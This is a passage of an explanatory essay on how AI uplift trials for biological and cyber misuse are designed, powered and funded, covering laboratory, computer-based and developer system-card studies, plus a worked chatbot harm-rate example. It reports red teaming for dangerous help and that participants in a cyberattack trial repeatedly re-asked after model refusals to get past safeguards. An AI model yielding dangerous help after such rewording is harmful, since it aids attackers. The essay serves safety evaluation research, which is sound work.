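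Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Recoding one step

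One interpretation of these results was that AI can explain a procedure but can't supply *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people acquire by doing something. If so, better models would make little difference. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, worked with RAND to test this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the results.

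Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials from a list and then use them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly four in five of those 56 appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. The researchers therefore recoded the step according to what each person used in their last attempt, and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials and another 4 had used the right ones with the wrong method.

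| | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made workable choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

The recoding changes the likely reason people failed, and therefore the forecast for newer models, but not how many people completed the task. Under the original coding, only four people had made a bad choice that better advice could have prevented. If all 60 had chosen well and 21% had then succeeded, about 13 would have finished. The same calculation with the recoded figures gives about 25.

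The 41% is an upper estimate. People who chose well were probably more able than the rest, so the others might have failed at the hands-on step more often. Coding people by their last attempt also misclassifies anyone who chose well, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong materials. With only 29 people, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 26% to 59% for the true rate.

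These counts cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether people without AI chose better. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. The AI group was ahead at every step except finishing this task.

Researchers can define success at each step of a trial so that participants can't achieve it just by asking for everything. They should record what participants used as well as what they requested, and the people coding these records should not know who eventually succeeded. Researchers rarely need this detail to decide whether AI had an effect, but they need it to explain a null result.

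Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. It is hard to predict how much larger from the models' advice alone, because people may still ignore or misapply a correct answer, as many chatbot users did in the UK health trial.

### Large gains at a computer

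Novices gained far more from AI in a study by SecureBio, university researchers and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked at a computer on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of them.

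Only ten people in the study, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer computational tasks, usually one each. Some participants in both groups had previously tested language models or practised writing prompts for them, so they may have used AI better than most novices would. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time, so the evidence that novices beat experts is weaker than the evidence that they gained from AI. Like the uplift ratio, the fourfold figure doesn't show how reliable the novices became.

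Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the contrast with the Active Site trial, whose interval ends at 2.62, just below the 2.63 where this one starts. The age of the models doesn't explain it either, because people in both studies could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things.

Experts usually write test questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. A participant can give such a question to a model and copy the answer, and in this study the models alone often did better than the novices using them. In a laboratory, participants first have to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. Many people in the Active Site trial did badly even at choosing materials, which needed no practical skill, because they had to supply the relevant information themselves.

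The measured effect of AI also depends on how long participants have. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of finding a workable plan in one afternoon from 20% to 80%. Over eight weeks, 70% of people with only the internet might find a plan, compared with 80% of those with AI. If one in five people with a plan then succeeds at the hands-on work, AI raises the completion rate only from 14% to 16%. A one-afternoon computer-based study would report a fourfold gain, while an eight-week laboratory trial would probably report no significant difference.

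The two kinds of study therefore suit different decisions. A computer-based study gives an early sign that a model can supply knowledge that used to require an expert. A laboratory trial shows whether that knowledge changes what people can do, but it takes much longer, and the models it tests may be out of date by the time it ends.

### A trial in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people below expert level between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half could not. The participants attempted three challenges, each a complete practice attack with several steps.

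Most effects on completion were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. As in the laboratory, a task that almost nobody can finish can't show much difference between the groups. It also gives only limited information about the absolute level of danger. If none of about 78 people with AI had completed a challenge, the true success rate could still have been as high as 4%.

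On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more. If half the participants were novices and about half of all participants completed the challenge, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 31 points, so the trial can't show which group gained more.

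Novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did not help equally with everything that followed. If so, a trial with only short beginner tasks would overestimate how much AI helps with a complete attack.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. Comparing speed only among people who finish can hide a real gain, because AI may enable slow workers to finish who would otherwise have given up, and their times make the AI group's average slower.

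The models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to ask three or more further times. Because the trial tested the models with their safeguards, it may understate how much they could help an attacker who got around the safeguards. Refusals do not always make much difference, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the safeguards.

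The results are also out of date. Every Claude model in the RAND trial was older than Claude Opus 4.8, and by June 2026 Anthropic was describing its new Claude Mythos 5 as far ahead of Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity tests.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have to judge how dangerous a model is before they release it, so they run quicker trials and publish the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial with people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants spent up to two days on a written plan, in groups of 8 to 10. Anthropic compared people who had its Claude model with people who had only basic internet resources, because the internet was the easiest alternative to obtain. Amazon has since run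 the much larger trial of written plans described earlier.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a small trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | People or runs | Average number of fatal errors |
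|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Significantly worse than with Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 |

Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people using Mythos Preview averaged fewer than 1.8 fatal errors. The average was 4.3, and even the best protocol had two. A group of twelve is enough to show that its average was not close to that threshold. But the average can be high even if one protocol is dangerously good, so Anthropic could also have set a threshold for the best result.

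The comparison with people who had only the internet is much less precise. If the number of fatal errors varies between people with a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error for comparing 12 people with 6 is 2.1 errors. A model that truly prevented 1.5 fatal errors per protocol would then fail to produce a significant result about seven times in ten. Anthropic found a significant difference, so it can conclude that Mythos Preview helped, but a weaker model tested in the same way could easily have appeared harmless.

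Both groups with AI share the internet-only group as their comparison, so it should have been the largest, but it was the smallest. Adding six people to it would have reduced the margin from 2.1 errors to 1.7 under the same assumption.

The last row of the table uses a *historical control*, a comparison group from an earlier study. People using Opus 4.5 made fewer fatal errors than people using its successor, Opus 4.6, but this is weak evidence that the newer model was less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. The people were also different, and with ten in each group, a gap of one error could easily be due to chance.

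Historical controls save money because nobody has to recruit the older model's users again. They are risky even when the instructions stay the same, since the graders may become stricter or the new volunteers may have more experience with AI. The Opus 4.5 trial had its own internet-only group of 11, so comparing each model with the control group from its own trial, and then comparing the two gains, would be an improvement. Randomly assigning new volunteers to the old model, the new model or the internet alone would be better still. Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't mention random assignment.

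In the same system card, Anthropic describes an "uplift trial" in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical attack. The card mentions no comparison group working without the model. External experts rated the quality of each plan and how much the model had contributed to it, and no plan scored highly on both. This is an uplift trial only in a loose sense, because the experts had to guess what the participants would have written without AI.

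### Newer system cards

Later system cards rely even more on such judgments. For Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model (*red teaming*). They rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median score was 2. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. When three people disagree this much, the result depends heavily on whom the developer invites.

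Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert on language models, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. They may have, but every team used a language model, so the generalists might have come just as close to the specialists without one.

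Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar claims from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

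These answers are poor substitutes for a comparison group. The software developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In the Active Site trial, the people who had never tried AI on the task were the most convinced that it would have helped. Participants in Anthropic's exercises may well be right, especially about work outside their field, but giving a few similar people the same 16 hours without AI would be much better evidence.

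An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that a well-resourced team probably can't use the model to replace the rare expertise needed for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. But it objects that this conclusion depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of this risk. Mowshowitz doubts that the method will reveal a sudden jump in danger before it happens.

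Anthropic has a reason to care less than it once did about comparison groups that use only the internet. It already treats its recent models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and it applies safeguards accordingly, so another trial confirming that AI helps such people would not change that decision. The remaining question is whether a model can replace top experts. The most useful comparison groups for that would be ordinary biologists and top experts, both working without AI.

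Anthropic also applies some conclusions about one model to the next. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argues in part that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of its weaknesses. This is reasonable for one small step, but it creates the "boiling frog" risk described earlier unless someone occasionally repeats the full comparison.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

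Critics can argue that a trial of novices finds little effect because novices are the people least able to use what AI offers. They face many obstacles that AI can't remove, while a trained person may need help with only one. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 saw the same pattern, in which users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes and other users carried them forward.

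The results for Mythos Preview seem to support this objection. Experts using it consistently produced largely feasible plans, whereas every plan by the biologists without weapons experience had critical shortcomings. However, Anthropic says that experts can find workable routes without the model, so their success doesn't show how much AI adds. Anthropic made a stronger claim about Mythos 5, judging that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

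One reply, made by Zhang and colleagues, is that experts are few and many of them could already do harm, so the greater danger may come from giving new people the ability. They warn that the number of people with access to rare knowledge is growing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, novices are closer to being dangerous than their failures in an eight-week trial suggest.

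The word "novice" also covers very different people.

| Study | Participants |
|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, half of them from biological fields |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten people from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific backgrounds who could program |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and people with technical backgrounds, all below expert level |
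| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | PhD-level biologists without weapons experience |

Anthropic's choice of participants is a sensible compromise because they understand the subject well enough to use good advice but lack the specialised knowledge that the model might supply. Active Site's participants resemble someone starting with almost no knowledge, so a null result for them is weak evidence about how AI would affect a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but all their participants had little experience, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference.

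The choice of participants also determines which dangers a trial can detect. Suppose 1,000 untrained people and 10 experts attempt some harmful act. If AI raises the untrained people's success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and the experts' rate from 20% to 40%, it adds two successes among each. A trial would need about 7,800 untrained people per group to detect the first change, but only about 80 experts per group to detect the second. No laboratory trial could recruit that many untrained people, so researchers have to give them easier tasks or measure partial progress. Recruiting 80 experts per group would be difficult but possible, and a developer would learn far more from a trial of that size than from another panel of ten.

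## Estimating a harm rate and budgeting the studies behind it

To estimate how much harm an AI causes, researchers have to combine how often it is wrong, what each kind of user then does, and what those users would have done without it. In a hypothetical example, clinicians and the public both use a medical chatbot. It is wrong more often for the public because they leave out details a clinician would mention. A *harmful decision* in this example is one that could injure a patient if carried out.

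| | Clinicians | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful decision when it is wrong | 15% | 70% |
| Harmful decision when it is right | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful decisions with the chatbot | 0.79% | 4.72% |
| Harmful decisions without it | 1.2% | 5% |

The fourth row follows from the assisted-error identity. For clinicians it is 0.02 × 0.15 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.79%, and for the public it is 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 4.72%.

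The overall harm rate depends on who uses the chatbot. If clinicians make 20% of the decisions and the public 80%, the rate is 0.2 × 0.79% + 0.8 × 4.72% = 3.9%. With equal shares, it is 2.8%. A developer that signed up more hospitals could therefore report a large fall in the harm rate without making the chatbot safer for either group.

Each group's share has to be its share of decisions, not of users. If clinicians are 20% of users but each asks five times as many questions as a member of the public, they make 56% of the decisions and the rate is 2.5%.

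### Gross and net harm

The 3.9% harm rate for assisted decisions is a gross rate, because it includes harmful decisions that people would have made anyway. Without the chatbot, the 20/80 mix gives 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2%, so the chatbot lowers the rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

A small net benefit can hide a lot of new harm. In 10,000 decisions, about 424 would be harmful without the chatbot and 393 with it. The chatbot might prevent 31 harmful decisions and cause none, or prevent all 424 and cause 393 new ones. A trial that compares separate groups can't show which happened, because nobody makes the same decision both with and without the chatbot. The difference matters to the people harmed and to the developer, who can try to remove harm the chatbot causes but has less control over mistakes people would make regardless.

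The net figure also depends heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose the 5% rate came from people who had only the internet, but one in ten of the public's real decisions would otherwise have gone to a clinician, where the rate is 1.2%. The public's rate without the chatbot is then 4.6%, and the overall benefit disappears.

Total harm also depends on the number of uses and the severity of the harm. With 10 million decisions a year, the chatbot leads to about 31,000 fewer harmful decisions. But serious injuries still increase if harmful decisions made with the chatbot are over 8% more likely to cause them than those made without it. A free chatbot may also prompt people to act on complaints they would have safely ignored. If that increases the number of decisions by more than 8%, total harm rises even though the harm rate has fallen.

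Researchers can also convert injuries to a common scale, such as days of health lost. They should still report deaths, serious injuries and minor ones separately, because people disagree about how many minor injuries are as bad as one serious injury.

### Which input needs another study?

Every figure in the table would come from a study with its own margin of error. To find each figure's contribution to the margin of error on the overall harm rate, researchers multiply the figure's margin by how much the harm rate changes per unit change in that figure. For example, each extra point on the chatbot's error rate for the public adds 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.02), or 0.54 points, to the overall harm rate. If the figures come from separate samples, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions.

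| Input | Decisions observed | Margin of error | Contribution to the margin for net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, without the chatbot (5%) | 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.1 points |
| Public, when it is right (2%) | 1,000 | ±0.9 | ±0.7 |
| How often it is wrong for the public (4%) | 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±0.7 |
| Public, when it is wrong (70%) | 200 | ±6.4 | ±0.2 |
| All four inputs for clinicians | As for the public | | ±0.2 |
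| Combined | | | ±1.5 |

The net effect is therefore a fall of 0.3 points, give or take 1.5, so the chatbot might prevent up to 1.8 harmful decisions per 100 or add up to 1.1.

The best use of extra money would be to enlarge the group without the chatbot. Raising it from 1,000 people to 4,000 would cut the overall margin of error from 1.5 points to 1.1, and would cost £6,750 at the £2.25 a person that the UK chatbot trial paid. More data on clinicians would change almost nothing. Measuring the 70% more precisely would also barely help, even though it is the most alarming number in the example, because it applies to only 4% of the public's decisions.

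Even so, no affordable study could confirm a benefit as small as 0.3 points, because it would need about 66,000 people per group by the formula for rare harms given earlier. A developer with this evidence should say that the chatbot's net effect is unknown and that its users make harmful decisions about 4% of the time.

The answer changes if the question is about injuries. Researchers might know only that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 harmful decisions injures someone, a twentyfold range. Following up a few thousand real users would then be worth more than any further trial with written scenarios.

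### Applying the rates to other people

Reweighting assumes that people outside the trial respond to the chatbot as similar people did inside it. This assumption may fail for a group as broad as "the public". Suppose over-75s made 10% of the public's decisions in the trial, and 12% of their decisions were harmful, compared with 3.9% of everyone else's. In a town where over-75s make 30% of the decisions, the public's rate would be 6.3% instead of 4.7%, even if the rate within each age group stayed the same.

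Weighting cannot produce a harm rate for a group that the study did not test. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The results may apply to lawyers, but the trial itself provides no evidence that they do.

The chatbot and the questions must also be similar, since an AI that is wrong about 4% of coughs and rashes may be wrong about a far larger share of drug interactions. People's alternatives to the chatbot must be similar too. In a country with a free night-time nurse line, the assisted rates might still apply, but the net benefit might not.

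A small local study is a useful check on the trial's harm rate. Among 300 decisions by the public, the trial's rate of 4.72% predicts about 14 harmful ones. A count above 22 would strongly suggest that the rate doesn't apply locally.

### What the studies cost

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or $80 per hour of scheduled laboratory time. The trial would have needed about 634 participants to detect a doubling at the success rate it found. That would have cost $7.9 million if all costs rose in proportion, but some, such as the cost of designing the tasks, would not rise.

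Righetti argues that this is comparable to the cost of a good benchmark. He estimates that two sets of biology questions for AI models, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Benchmarks should cost much less per model, because developers can rerun them on every new one. But much of their value came from showing that models were still worse than experts, and models now seem to pass most benchmarks within months.

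Reader studies are cheaper. In the fully crossed design described earlier, 12 readers each read 200 cases twice, for a total of 4,800 readings. At three minutes each, that is 240 hours, or 20 per reader. Reading time can vary several-fold with the type of image.

| Images | Time per reading | Hours for 4,800 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mammograms | 35 to 76 seconds | 47 to 101 |
| Chest CT scans, average of several studies | 2.7 minutes | 216 |
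| Three-dimensional breast scans | 2.8 minutes | 225 |
| PET/CT scans for prostate cancer | 6.8 minutes | 545 |
| Lung-screening CT scans, four radiologists in one UK trial | 7.0 to 12.4 minutes | 560 to 992 |

*Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* quotes the mammogram times. The time for three-dimensional breast scans comes from *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, where individual readers' averages ranged from 0.9 to 4.6 minutes. The two CT figures come from *Pricing and cost-saving potential for deep-learning computer-aided lung nodule detection software* and *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*. They differ so much that researchers should time a few readers before writing a budget.

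The AI also changes how long each reading takes. In the studies of chest CT, software that showed its marks from the start saved 77 seconds a scan, while software that readers consulted afterwards added 33 to 41 seconds. If half of 4,800 readings used the AI, showing the marks from the start would save about 51 hours in total, and showing them afterwards would add 22 to 27.

Reader training also takes time and is easy to leave out of a budget. The prostate scan study, *A VISION Substudy of Reader Agreement on 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET/CT Scan Interpretation*, gave its readers four hours of training and two hours of practice cases before 16.5 hours of reading. The same six hours for each of 12 readers would add 72 hours to the 240.

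Full budgets for reader studies are hard to find, but *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants* reports that checking a research scan cost about $23, 70% of which paid for just under five minutes of a radiologist's work. That implies at least $190 an hour, or about $60,000 for 312 hours. Most of those prices are over ten years old, so a study today would probably cost more. Finding 100 patients with confirmed cancer may cost more than the reading.

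Screening trials cost a lot in total but little per person. In 2025 the UK government promised £11 million for the EDITH trial (*World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*), in which nearly 700,000 women were due to take part (BBC News, *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*). That is about £16 per woman. The health service was going to screen these women anyway, so the trial doesn't have to pay for most of their screening.

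### Ways to save

The simplest way to save participants is to test several models against one control group. Three separate trials with 300 people per group need 1,800 participants, but one trial with three AI groups and a shared control group needs 1,200. If the control group does badly by chance, however, all three models will look better than they are. It helps to make the control group larger than each AI group, ideally by a factor of the square root of the number of models. With 1,200 people and three models, that means about 440 controls and 253 people per model.

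EDITH is testing five AI platforms at 30 sites. If the women were split equally into six groups, one for each platform and one for standard reading, each group would have about 117,000 women, more than twice as many as each group in the Swedish MASAI trial.

Active Site saved money differently, by giving one group every leading model. This is realistic, since an attacker could use them all, and Righetti notes that adding a model is easy once participants are in place. But the trial can't show which model helped, and it provides very little evidence about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Active Site added on days 28 and 35 of the 39-day study.

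A study that compares two models doesn't need participants who will work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Measuring progress throughout also yields more information from each participant than recording only whether they finished.

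Researchers can also analyse the results partway through and stop if the answer is already clear. They have to plan for this, because testing at the usual 0.05 cut-off both halfway and at the end raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. A cut-off of 0.029 at both points brings it back to 5%. Researchers who would otherwise need 1,200 people must be prepared to recruit up to about 1,330, but will need only about 1,020 on average if the effect is as large as expected.

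In a misuse trial, I would be much readier to stop for danger than for safety, and a developer should be too.

Halfway through a study, the margin of error is about 41% wider than it will be at the end, so an early result that looks harmless is less able to rule out a real effect. Stopping early also saves little when outcomes take a long time to appear, because recruitment may be over by then. The MASAI trial finished recruiting in December 2022, long before anyone could count the cancers that screening had missed.

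Staged testing means running a cheap test on every model and an expensive one only on those that cause concern. Suppose a benchmark run costs $10,000, an online user trial $150,000 and a laboratory trial $1.9 million. Giving 12 models a year the laboratory trial would cost $22.8 million. If all 12 take the benchmark, four go on to the user trial and one goes on to the laboratory, the total is $2.6 million. But if each of the first two stages catches 90% of the dangerous models it tests, 19% of dangerous models never reach the laboratory. The first stage also has to clear some models as safe, and biology benchmarks can no longer do this if every leading model scores highly on them. Simulated users did much better than real people in the UK chatbot trial, so they are a poor choice for a stage that can clear a model, but they can expose faulty instructions before a trial starts.

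Cutting participants' pay is a false economy. METR would have saved about $49,000 on its first trial of software developers by paying its later, lower rate, but that lower rate probably contributed to the refusals described earlier.

### Trials every six months

Even a well-funded trial may finish too late to inform a model's release. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, a quarter of the time Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory.

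Righetti proposes that developers keep running benchmarks at every release, while separate trials, perhaps two a year, check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. If a trial showed more danger than the benchmarks suggested, developers would tighten the safeguards on models already in use. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download. It also doesn't work where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

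This is a sensible plan, but six months is optimistic. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. On that timetable, a model released just after one trial began would wait six months for the next to start, two for it to finish and six for its results, or 14 months in all. Running trials every three months would reduce the wait to 11 months. Keeping the six-month interval but publishing within a month of each trial's end would reduce it to nine, and would cost less than doubling the number of trials.

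Two trials a year would also take a long time to show whether a benchmark is any good. After two years there would be four results, and if each were as imprecise as Active Site's, almost any benchmark would appear consistent with them. The trials would need larger groups or easier tasks. Righetti also suggests a trial that keeps recruiting and adds models as they come out, which would shorten the wait and keep the control group up to date.

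He argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because trial results arrive late. Filters for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a developer that waits for the result will be unprotected for months afterwards.

A trial is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model needs a $5 million safeguard, and expects $50 million of harm if the model needs the safeguard but doesn't have it. Without a trial, the developer should buy the safeguard. A perfect trial would let the developer spend the $5 million only when necessary, an average of $1 million, so the trial is worth up to $4 million. If the chance were 90%, the trial would be worth only $0.5 million, and the developer should skip it and build the safeguard.

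Estimating the harm itself is the hard part of that calculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a rough way to turn a trial result into a risk, but it relies on opinion that nobody can check against a record of past attacks.

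### Who should pay, and who should run the trials?

Developers profit from the models, so there is a good case for making them pay for trials. But a developer that pays for its own trial can choose an easy question or decline to publish the answer. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Righetti suggests pooling companies' contributions or having government AI safety institutes run the trials. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation.

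Paskov and colleagues see a particular role for governments and charities in funding work that no single organisation has a reason to pay for. Shared tasks and control groups are examples, since every developer benefits from them whether or not it helps pay for them. Public money also makes sense where the public service is the buyer, as with EDITH.

A study isn't independent if the company controls access, even if its funding is independent. METR's tests of Opus 5.5 were unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is much better than no disclosure,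 but outsiders still can't check the reasoning.

People who run a trial should therefore secure the right to publish and access to a fixed version of the model before they start. Researchers who depend on a developer for their next model may find these terms hard to negotiate alone, which is a reason for a government institute to negotiate for them. Righetti thinks skilled staff, especially people who can organise a large trial, are scarcer than money. A permanent team could reuse its tasks, laboratory and ethics approvals instead of spending another year setting them up for each trial.
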